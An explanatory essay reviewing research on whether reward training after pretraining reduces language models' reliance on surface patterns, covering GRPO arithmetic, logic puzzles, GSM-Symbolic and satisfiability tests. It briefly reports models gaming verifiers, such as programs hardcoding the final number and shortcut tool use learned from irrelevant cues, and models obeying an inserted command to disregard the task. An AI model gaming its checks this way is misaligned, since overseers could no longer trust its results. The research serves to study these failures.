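# Does reinforcement learning after pretraining reduce language models' reliance on surface patterns?

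## What surface patterns are and how rewards train a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the longest stage of its development, the network learns to predict each token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, using the tokens before it. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. Since the end of 2024, developers have put much more of their post-training effort into reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the rewarded ones more probable.

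Researchers disagree about whether this reward training makes a model depend less on surface patterns. A surface pattern is a feature of the text, such as a name, number, phrasing or format, that can change without changing the logic of the problem.

Language models' reliance on surface patterns begins with the pretraining objective. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss over all the training text. A phrase that occurs ten thousand times therefore counts ten thousand times as much as one that occurs once. The loss depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. If a riddle nearly always appears with the same names and the same solution, a model can predict the solution from the names.

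In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this objective that models would do better on common tasks and common word sequences, even where probability ought to be irrelevant. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 matched this prediction. It gave the correct answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so these figures are out of date, but the explanation still matters. McCoy and colleagues left later training stages out of their analysis because they conjectured that pretraining, which is much longer, shapes a model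 more.

A surface pattern is something in the text, which distinguishes it from token bias and shortcuts. Token bias is a systematic shift in a model's answers when only logically irrelevant tokens change. Experimenters measure it by rewording logic problems. A shortcut is a way of getting the rewarded answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require. Shortcuts often use surface patterns, but a plain guess is also a shortcut.

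### New names and a new speaker

An island has two kinds of inhabitants. Knights make only true statements, and knaves make only false ones. Ava says, "Ben is a knave." Ben says, "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, his statement would be true, so Ava would be a knight too. But then her statement that he is a knave would also be true, which is a contradiction. So Ben is a knave, and Ava, who told the truth, is a knight.

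If we rename the speakers Ngozi and Thorvald, every step of the argument still holds, and the first speaker is still the knight. Renaming them is a surface change, an edit that alters the wording but keeps the logical structure.

A structural change alters the puzzle's logic, for instance by adding steps, combining skills in a new way or requiring a new method. Suppose that a third islander, Cleo, says, "Ava and Ben are of the same kind." *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) explains that each speaker in such a puzzle adds one true-or-false variable and one constraint. Two speakers allow four possible answers, and three allow eight. To classify Cleo, the solver must first work out what Ava and Ben are. They are of different kinds, so Cleo's statement is false and she is a knave. A structural change can also involve changing very little of the text. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us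 is a knave," the solution to the two-speaker puzzle reverses, and Ava becomes the knave.

A model that solves the puzzle with Ngozi and Thorvald may still fail when Cleo is added, because it could have stored the puzzle as a template with blanks for the names. The template would give the right answer to every renamed copy, but it has no entry for a third speaker and gives exactly the wrong answer when Ben's sentence changes. Passing the renaming test therefore shows little more than that the model doesn't depend on those particular names.

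In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on knights-and-knaves puzzles and then altered the puzzles the models had solved. The models failed more often after a change to a statement than after most changes to the language, such as unusual names or a new order of speakers. But when the researchers swapped the labels, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell nearly to zero even though the logic was the same. Robustness to one surface change therefore does not guarantee robustness to another. The models did not rely only on memorization, since training on puzzles with one number of speakers generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers.

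Failure after a structural change is harder to interpret than failure after a renaming. An extra speaker makes a puzzle harder for any solver, even one that reasons soundly but sometimes makes mistakes. If accuracy drops when the number of speakers rises from two to eight, the cause may therefore be unrelated to wording.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but on different text. The model learns to imitate given solutions token by token. For a problem X with solution Y, the loss is −Σ log P(Y_t | X, Y_<t), where the sum is over the solution's tokens. Every token has the same weight in this sum, whether it carries the solution's logic or only its wording.

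In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers instead of learning from a given solution. Training raises the expected reward of those answers, usually minus a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The base model is the model as it was before the reward training under study, and it may already have gone through SFT or other post-training.

The reward can come from people or from a program. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. This suits requests with no single correct answer, such as explaining an economic concept. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier decides whether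 an output earns the reward. If the task is to sum all primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with 77. If the task is to write code, it runs the code against tests. A correct output typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. RLVR relies on the assumption that the verifier accepts only what the task's designer intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models for which this assumption failed.

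An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward also depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct, so a right answer earns less if the argument for it is bad. Process rewards require some judge of the steps, which can be wrong. Most of the RLVR experiments discussed here use outcome rewards, which are easy to compute and hard to dispute. Under these rewards, a stored template and a derivation earn the same score whenever both end in "Ava is a knight".

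### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RLVR algorithm. For each prompt the model produces a group of G rollouts, a rollout being one complete answer sampled during training. The verifier gives rollout i the reward r_i, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so unnecessary or mistaken steps in a successful answer also become more probable.

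Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one prompt. Four use a memorized shortcut and four derive the answer, and the derivation succeeds three times in four. The shortcut always succeeds on a familiar prompt, one close to what the model has memorized, and always fails on an altered prompt.

| | Familiar prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shortcut rollouts | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct derivation rollouts | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
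| Mean reward | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.484 |
| Advantage of each correct rollout | +0.38 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of each incorrect rollout | −2.65 | −0.77 |
| Average advantage of the shortcut | +0.38 | −0.77 |
| Average advantage of derivation | −0.38 | +0.77 |

On the familiar prompt, the one failed derivation outweighs the three successful ones, so the update favours the shortcut. On the altered prompt, the same algorithm and reward favour derivation. An outcome reward therefore discourages a shortcut only where the shortcut fails more often than derivation on the training prompts.

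Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version. Let p be the share of rollouts that reason correctly, α the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, β the probability that flawed reasoning reaches it, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of correct reasoning approaches (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and that of flawed reasoning approaches −p(α − β)/σ, so correct reasoning has a positive average advantage only when α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, because pretraining has given models strong logical habits, and prove that GRPO then makes correct reasoning more common. The familiar prompt breaks that assumption, with α at 0.75 and β at 1. They acknowledge such exceptions, in which a bias from pretraining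 happens to produce the right answer and the reward strengthens that bias.

Real training mixes both kinds of prompt. If the model cannot tell them apart and uses the shortcut in half its rollouts on each, the figures in the table balance when about a third of the prompts are altered. Below that share, the average update reinforces the shortcut. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the break-even share because it magnifies advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts get the same reward. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division, which would lower the break-even share in the example to a quarter. A model that can recognize familiar prompts avoids the trade-off, because it can recall answers to those, derive answers to the others, and earn the reward on both.

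The model also stops learning from the reward when all eight rollouts succeed, because every reward then equals the mean and no advantage remains, whatever methods the rollouts used. Wen and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning, according to another language model used to grade the reasoning. The proportion of correct answers with sound reasoning kept rising throughout the run, as one would expect from their theorem.

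A rollout that reaches the right answer by luck receives as high an advantage as one that reaches it by reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) isolates this luck component and finds it most clearly in tasks with a bounded set of answers. A blind guess is right one time in four on the two-speaker puzzle and one time in 256 on an eight-speaker puzzle. But GRPO also uses failed rollouts as evidence. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update strengthens features that are more common in successful rollouts than in failed rollouts of the same prompt. In that controlled study, invalid shortcuts stayed rare under reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on filtered samples led to many more of them.

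*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of training prompts can matter. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using an outcome reward and eight rollouts per prompt. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and called for web search; the other half were mathematical and called for a Python interpreter. The researchers gave the factual questions an irrelevant cue, an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. When they tested the trained model on mathematics problems, its web search rate was 23.4% with the cue and 1.7% without it. On a set of grade-school problems, the cue also lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

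They then varied how reliably the cue went with factual questions. At 100% reliability, the cue raised the search rate on the harder mathematics set by 21.7 percentage points, and at 80% by 11.7. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it stayed around the level of a model trained without any cue. A minority of counterexamples was therefore enough to prevent the shortcut, though the exact threshold may not generalize because the sweep used a single cue and one training run per setting. The shortcut appeared only for web search, which the model had learned to use well. Cues for the Python interpreter had little effect, and the model had made hardly any progress on the mathematics questions. A model that is getting better at a task may therefore be more exposed to such shortcuts.

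Yang and colleagues also removed the shortcut without changing the prompts. They added a step-level reward in which a language model judged each tool call and subtracted 0.5 for every unnecessary one. This reduced the effect of the cue to between 0.0 and 0.3 percentage points, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of reward training compares the same base model before and after training, gives both versions equal token budgets, and uses matched pairs of problems that were absent from training. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

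Only an experiment that starts from one base model and changes the reward training alone can isolate its effect. Xie and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1, one of the first models with extensive reward training, solved 86% of eight-speaker puzzles, while the best of the other models they tested solved 11%. This gap can't be attributed to reward training, because o1 may also differ from the other models in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning, and it spent extra computation on each answer. A comparison with SFT must also match the training data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT transferred less well than reinforcement learning when it received one correct solution per prompt, and about equally well when it received as many rollouts in total as reinforcement learning did.

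A matched pair consists of an original problem and an altered copy that differs only by the edit. If the edit is structural, the copy should have a different answer, because otherwise a model can get it right by repeating the original one. The puzzle generator of Xie and colleagues ensures this when it changes a puzzle's statements. They summarize the result as accuracy × (1 − consistency), where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. Researchers need to report accuracy alongside any such score. For example, a hypothetical base model might solve 20% of the originals and 15% of the altered copies, then 90% and 70% after training. The gap would grow from 5 points to 20, even though the trained model is far better at the altered problems.

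Reward training often makes models write longer answers, and longer answers tend to be better, so a fair comparison needs to control for the number of tokens used. Lambert notes that evaluators seldom do this. Controlling for it can reverse a ranking. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), reasoning models generally did better without their written thinking stage than with it when both versions used a similar number of tokens. With only one attempt allowed, skipping the stage helped at low token limits and hurt at high ones. Models in *ReasonLab* (2026) used between 7% and 20% of the reasoning tokens allowed, so evaluators need to measure the tokens actually used rather than only set the same limit for both models.

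The number of attempts belongs to the budget as well. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model produces n answers and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct answers among eight, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is already 0.93. Base models often trail their reward-trained versions at pass@1 and catch up when k is large. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such a comparison makes sense only at a stated budget. Wen and colleagues object to the measure itself, since it counts right answers from bad arguments. When they required sound reasoning as well, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent mathematics competitions for every k up to 1,024. Their measure is stricter and probably closer to what matters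 here, but it relies on a language model to judge the reasoning.

The hardest condition to guarantee is that the test problems were absent from training, because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. Developers can search that data for overlapping word sequences, and Lambert recounts that one such search found questions from a standard mathematics test in a popular training set. However, this kind of search would miss a paraphrased problem. Problems from competitions held after pretraining ended are safer, and so are newly generated puzzles. Xie and colleagues estimate that their generator can produce about 10^24 different eight-speaker puzzles, though a new puzzle may still closely resemble the training puzzles in form. The term out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore means little until the experimenter says how the test problems differ from the training problems, whether in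 names, number of speakers or solution method.

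## Logic and arithmetic problems with the wording changed

Researchers were testing language models on matched pairs of logic problems before the first models with extensive reward training appeared. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested nine models for token bias, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3. These models are now obsolete, but later studies have faced the same difficulties in design and interpretation.

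### Bank tellers and celebrities

Many of their problems test for the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to think it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable. Because P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two events, the option with a single event is the right answer to every problem of this form, whatever the story.

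Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to help generate hundreds of new problems of this form and then altered them. In one set of 100, each story was about a celebrity, and the altered copy used an ordinary name instead, so that Taylor Swift became Lauren. GPT-4o, answering without worked examples, gave these results:

| | Right with the ordinary name | Wrong with the ordinary name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the celebrity | no change | 3 pairs |
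| Wrong with the celebrity | 19 pairs | no change |

In the other 78 pairs, GPT-4o was right both times or wrong both times. McNemar's test sets those pairs aside, because they contain no information about the direction of a shift. If the name made no difference, each of the remaining 22 pairs would be equally likely to land in either cell, like a coin toss. The chance of 19 or more landing on the side of the ordinary name would then be about 0.0004. For larger counts, a normal approximation is enough:

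z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

Here n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which the model solved only the original, and n₂₁ the number in which it solved only the altered copy. In the example, z = 16/√22, or about 3.4. Jiang and colleagues corrected for the false positives that come from running many such tests, which raised the probability to 0.003. The effect is large as well as significant, since GPT-4o's accuracy was 16 points higher without the celebrity.

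Without examples or an instruction to think step by step, seven of the nine models did significantly better with the ordinary name. The effect was much less common with other prompts. Jiang and colleagues write that they reject every null hypothesis in this test, but their full results show a significant effect in only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt.

Changing the extra event in a conjunction problem had a stronger effect. That event normally fits the story, as feminism fits Linda, which makes the wrong answer tempting. When the researchers substituted an unrelated event, such as learning the ukulele, GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 problems only in the altered version and 5 only in the original. The effect was significant in 51 of 54 combinations. But it almost disappeared for GPT-4o when the prompt included three worked examples, because the model then solved nearly every problem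 in both versions. So a bias that looks like an inability to reason can depend heavily on the prompt.

The paper's best-known result is also its hardest to interpret. Jiang and colleagues put one worked example in front of each of 500 problems, either the Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example, and 16 of 18 combinations showed a significant effect in the same direction. They attribute this to the name Linda, which is frequent in the literature. But the Bob example also has a different story, about an environmental campaigner, and lists the correct option second, whereas the Linda example lists it first. According to the paper's appendix, the correct option also comes first in four of the five kinds of test problem. A model that copied the position of the example's answer would therefore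 do better after the Linda example even if the name had no effect.

Jiang and colleagues also tested syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They replaced "all" and "some" with equivalent expressions such as "a subset of". Claude 3 Opus then did significantly worse under all six prompts, while Claude 3 Sonnet and both Llama 3 models did not do significantly worse under any of them. Across all models, 23 of 54 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant drop.

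### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren that need only the four basic operations. Because it is public, models may have seen its test questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of those questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables and adding conditions, such as that a division must come out whole. They generated 50 variants of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions.

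Other changes altered the structure of the problems. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A version with two extra clauses keeps that lower rate and adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, so the call costs $18.

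In a final set of problems, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models in all, and these four give an idea of the range (accuracy in percent):

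| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Most of the smaller ones lost several points, more from new numbers than from new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

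The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score in the table much more. Both o1 models had gone through extensive reward training. o1-preview lost only about half as many points as GPT-4o, but o1-mini lost nearly as many as GPT-4o. Extensive reward training can therefore coexist with this weakness. Whether it reduced the weakness is unclear, because all three are finished models that differ in more than their reward training.

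Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved variants of the same question in the prompt, none of which used the extra information. Llama 3 8B did about as badly as before, although some weaker models improved a lot. This makes it less likely that the models merely misunderstood the task. Still, a few of the added clauses are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, which a reader could reasonably take as a request to leave out the donated ones.

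### A statistical re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison between the original questions and the variants on 20 of the 25 models. All 20 have open weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Their main objection is that the drop for an individual model is often too small to be statistically significant. A score of 82% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so a drop of 6 or 7 points might be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that didn't account for this uncertainty in the score on the original questions. Długosz and colleagues concede in their appendix that their results lose significance under a different test, which Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had proposed, but they don't think the choice of test affects their main point.

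The 50 variants of a question are also not independent of each other. If a model can't solve the phone call problem, it will probably fail on most of its variants too. Długosz and colleagues deal with this by fitting a mixed model to each language model's answers. They write it as

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

which stands for

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u_Id

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u_Id is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates, which allows some questions to be harder than others in every version. The coefficient b then measures the effect of giving the same question new names and numbers. The odds ratio e^b was 0.23 for Microsoft's phi-2, so if phi-2 would solve an original question half the time, it would solve its variant about 19% of the time.

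To test significance, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement and refitted their statistical model, repeating this 2,000 times. Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant drop, but only phi-2's drop remained significant after correcting for the 20 tests.

The other models may still be affected by changes to names and numbers. In the re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was about 5 points. An effect of that size is hard to detect in any one model with only 100 original questions. However, the models all answered the same 100 originals, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. If these originals happen to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model will score lower on the variants.

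Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger ones, which suggests that the originals are easier. They measured the load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all its whole numbers, so that 44 and 58 together count for 3.4. When they added this measure to the mixed model alongside Variant, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight language models that had shown a significant drop.

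The numbers in a problem are part of its surface pattern, but larger numbers also make the calculation harder, so an arithmetic error on a variant is not evidence that the model memorized a template. For example, phi-2 solved 60% of the original problems and 40% of the variants when it did the arithmetic itself. When the prompt asked for a short Python program to do the arithmetic, it solved 63% of the originals and 67% of the variants.

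Długosz and colleagues tried the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two asked for Python code, and two kept ordinary language but reworded the worked examples. One of the reworded formats used headings for what was given and what to find. For five of the eight models, the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the variants was no longer statistically significant in any of the four formats. Mathstral 7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 82% of the originals and 75% of the variants with the standard prompt, but 78% of both with the headings. Its advantage on the original questions seems to have depended on the familiar prompt as well as the familiar question. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops in Mathstral and Gemma 2 9B other than patterns learned from training data.

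The comparison means little for Llama 3 8B, because just rewording the worked examples cut its score on the original questions from 55% to 21%, and the model often gave no answer. This is also a strong dependence on surface patterns, though in the prompt rather than in the problem.

The re-evaluation therefore weakens only one of the two main findings of GSM-Symbolic. Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which caused drops many times larger, or any of OpenAI's models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 100 seed problems, adding irrelevant sentences in five degrees of severity. GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy on problems with extra context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did well. All four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini,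 fell below that mark when the added text contradicted the task, for example with a command to disregard it. These failures may come from following an instruction the model should have ignored rather than from misreading the problem.

Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Długosz and colleagues compared a model before and after reward training. The closest comparison in the re-evaluation is between seven pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The gap between originals and variants was smaller after post-training in four pairs and larger in three. It shrank from 7.9 to 3.4 points for Gemma 2 9B and grew from 0.3 to 8.2 for the older Gemma 7B. These differences reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, and most are small enough to be noise.

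### One model before and after GRPO

Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, followed a single model through reward training with the GRPO algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, to solve school arithmetic problems from GSM8K by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language that is rare in training data. The model wrote some reasoning and then a program, which an interpreter ran. The model earned 1 point for a correct result, lost 1 point for a wrong result and lost half a point for code that failed to run. It could earn further points for following the required layout.

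Under this reward, the model's answers became shorter and, in most tests, worse. Pennino and colleagues then added a reward of 1 point for reasoning that was between 90 and 130 tokens long. In a third version, they also removed the penalty for moving away from the base model. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems solved by at least one of four programs, after 1,500 training steps. The harder problems are the GSM-Symbolic versions with two extra clauses.

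| | GSM8K, no example | Harder, no example | GSM8K, one example | Harder, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.637 | 0.298 | 0.814 | 0.588 |
| First reward | 0.667 | 0.198 | 0.672 | 0.201 |
| With length reward | 0.780 | 0.433 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Length reward, no penalty | 0.882 | 0.673 | 0.893 | 0.717 |

The two columns without a worked example are the most informative. Under the first reward, the model improved slightly on the kind of problem it trained on, but its score on the harder problems fell by a third. An evaluator who looked only at GSM8K would have seen just the small improvement. With the length reward and no penalty, the score on the harder problems more than doubled. The runs used the same base model, training problems and algorithm, so the reward design determined whether training helped or harmed the model's performance.

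Pennino and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty, which they think kept the model too close to its original behavior to learn a very different programming language. This seems to be at most part of the explanation. With one worked example in the prompt, adding only the length reward raised the score on the harder problems from 0.201 to 0.679 with the penalty still in place. Removing the penalty then added only 0.038. They did not try removing the penalty without adding the length reward, so the effect of removing it alone is unknown.

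The first reward also penalized wrong results more than code that failed to run, so broken code scored higher on average than a real attempt whenever the attempt would succeed less than a quarter of the time. All three designs shared this feature, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made the hardest training problems less useful. The interpreter also accepted programs that merely contained the final number. The researchers show an example of this shortcut and report that smaller models often wrote fixed values into their programs instead of general rules.

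They conclude that their method improves genuine symbolic reasoning and does not rely on memorized patterns. They don't provide evidence for the second claim, because an extra clause changes a problem's structure and they report no results for the GSM-Symbolic variants that differ only in names and numbers. A model that had learned to write better Prolog or longer reasoning would also do better on the harder problems. They also give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of how much the results vary between training runs. The experiment does show that "GRPO with a verifier" is too broad a description to predict what happens on altered problems.

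### Satisfiability problems

In school arithmetic, new numbers affect the difficulty of the calculation, and an extra clause changes both the length and the logic. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, avoided much of this overlap by using 2-SAT problems, in which they could alter these features separately. A 2-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of two things to hold, such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses and, if so, to give one.

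Each clause is equivalent to two implications. If Ana is not on the blue team, Ben must be on the red team, and if Ben is not on the red team, Ana must be on the blue team. The list is contradictory exactly when, for some statement, one chain of implications leads from the statement to its opposite and another leads back. An ordinary program can check this quickly. The researchers also used this structure to build problems with a logical core of known size and then change the text around it.

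The researchers tested seven public models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. In contradictory problems, accuracy fell sharply as the core, the set of clauses that contradict one another, grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B recognized 92% of the contradictions among 5 clauses and 40% of those among 100. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the figures were 83% and 0%. Some of these failures were due to the output limit rather than faulty logic, because the researchers counted any answer that exceeded the limit as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often exceeded it even on problems of moderate size.

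The researchers first turned the clauses into sentences with six fixed templates, on subjects such as teams, doors and room lights, and the models did about equally well with all six. But when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Faulty stories probably explain little of the loss, because a second check with a language model confirmed that 95% of the clauses had kept their meaning at the first attempt, and the researchers had most of the others rewritten. The researchers also report that models can recover the clauses from the stories when a prompt explicitly asks for them. The models seem to have trouble finding the logical structure in the text, which is almost trivial with the templates.

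Clause order had a significant effect in all four kinds of problem the researchers shuffled. Shuffling usually hurt, but it helped in problems where many variables had to be equal or opposite to each other. The researchers suspect that neighbouring clauses led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early. The position of the clause linking two otherwise separate parts of a problem made no significant difference. The models often restated the clauses as an unordered list before working on them.

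Adding distractors, which were clauses about new variables that had no bearing on the answer, lowered accuracy in three of the four kinds of problem when the core stayed the same size. Comparing problems with the same total number of clauses showed that part of this drop was due to length. For problems made up of equivalences, a small core with many distractors could be easier than a large core with none. A model that fails on a long problem may therefore be failing because of the problem's logic rather than the distractors.

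In another experiment, the researchers took 50 clauses and added a copy of them with new names, making 100 clauses. This was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. Noticing it could have saved work, though a sound solver that never looked for repetition would miss it too.

On satisfiable problems made up of 10 equivalence clauses, Llama 3.3 70B answered "satisfiable" every time but gave the required valid assignment in under 2% of cases. It also answered "satisfiable" on 88% of the contradictory problems, so its perfect score came from a bias toward that answer. An outcome reward for the yes-or-no answer would have reinforced this bias on every satisfiable training problem unless the verifier also checked the assignment.

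Es-sebbani and colleagues tested only finished models, with ten formulas for each setting. Their results show which changes to the text still cause trouble for models of this kind, but not whether reward training caused the models' strengths or weaknesses.

### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

The plausibility of a statement can matter in a syllogism, unlike in the satisfiability problems about Ana and Ben, because the reader may already believe the conclusion. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the premises are that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, and the conclusion is that some roses fade quickly. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips, but the content supports the wrong inference because some real roses do fade quickly. Jiang and colleagues cite Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), who found that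 language models reason better when the content of a problem supports the correct inference.

All 200 of their syllogisms have this invalid form, and the examples they give have believable conclusions. They tried to make the arguments even more persuasive by attributing the premises to respected sources, for example by saying that Bloomberg reported that roses are flowers and that research from MIT supported the claim about fading. GPT-4o did much worse with the sources. It solved 63 problems only when the sources were absent and 2 only when they were present. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse, but GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B did better. Of the 54 combinations of model and prompt, 16 did significantly worse with the sources and 20 did significantly better.

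If respected names made a conclusion more believable, replacing them with disreputable sources, such as an anonymous blog, should have reduced the harm. Without worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo solved 13 problems only under the respected names and 13 only under the disreputable ones. With three worked examples, it solved 10 only under the respected names and 30 only under the disreputable ones, which fits the idea that prestige misled the model. For this model, the presence of any source seems to explain part of the harm, and the source's reputation another part.

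Another limitation is that every argument is invalid, so the right answer is always no, and a model that becomes more inclined to say no will appear to reason better. When Llama 2 70B answered without worked examples, neither the new quantifiers nor the sources changed the outcome of any of its 200 pairs. This result reveals little about its reasoning, because a model that gives the same answer to everything would produce it too. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions would expose models that judge by plausibility or always say no, because both would wrongly reject them. For example, "all flowers are made of stone" and "all roses are flowers" together imply that all roses are made of stone.

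## Rare tasks and altered versions of famous puzzles

When a problem's names or numbers change, a model can still apply the method it learned from similar texts. This is harder in tests that use rare variants of common tasks, or famous puzzles edited so that the well-known solution is wrong.

### Rare tasks for an early reasoning model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied the first kind of test to o1-preview, a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. The model is now obsolete, but it allowed an early test of whether extensive reward training removes two effects that the researchers had already found in GPT-4. GPT-4 did better when the correct output was a probable piece of text (output probability) and when the task was common in the training data (task frequency).

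A shift cipher can show the effects of both task frequency and output probability. Each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer" with a shift of 13 and "Efmk tqdq" with a shift of 12. These two tasks differ in frequency, because a shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare. As a hidden message, "Stay here" has a higher output probability than "Here stay", but a solver that only moved each letter back would decode both equally well.

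o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. The effect also appeared when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and moved articles such as "the" in front of the preceding word. It often did better than the five earlier models in the comparison, but it followed the same trend. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct output was improbable.

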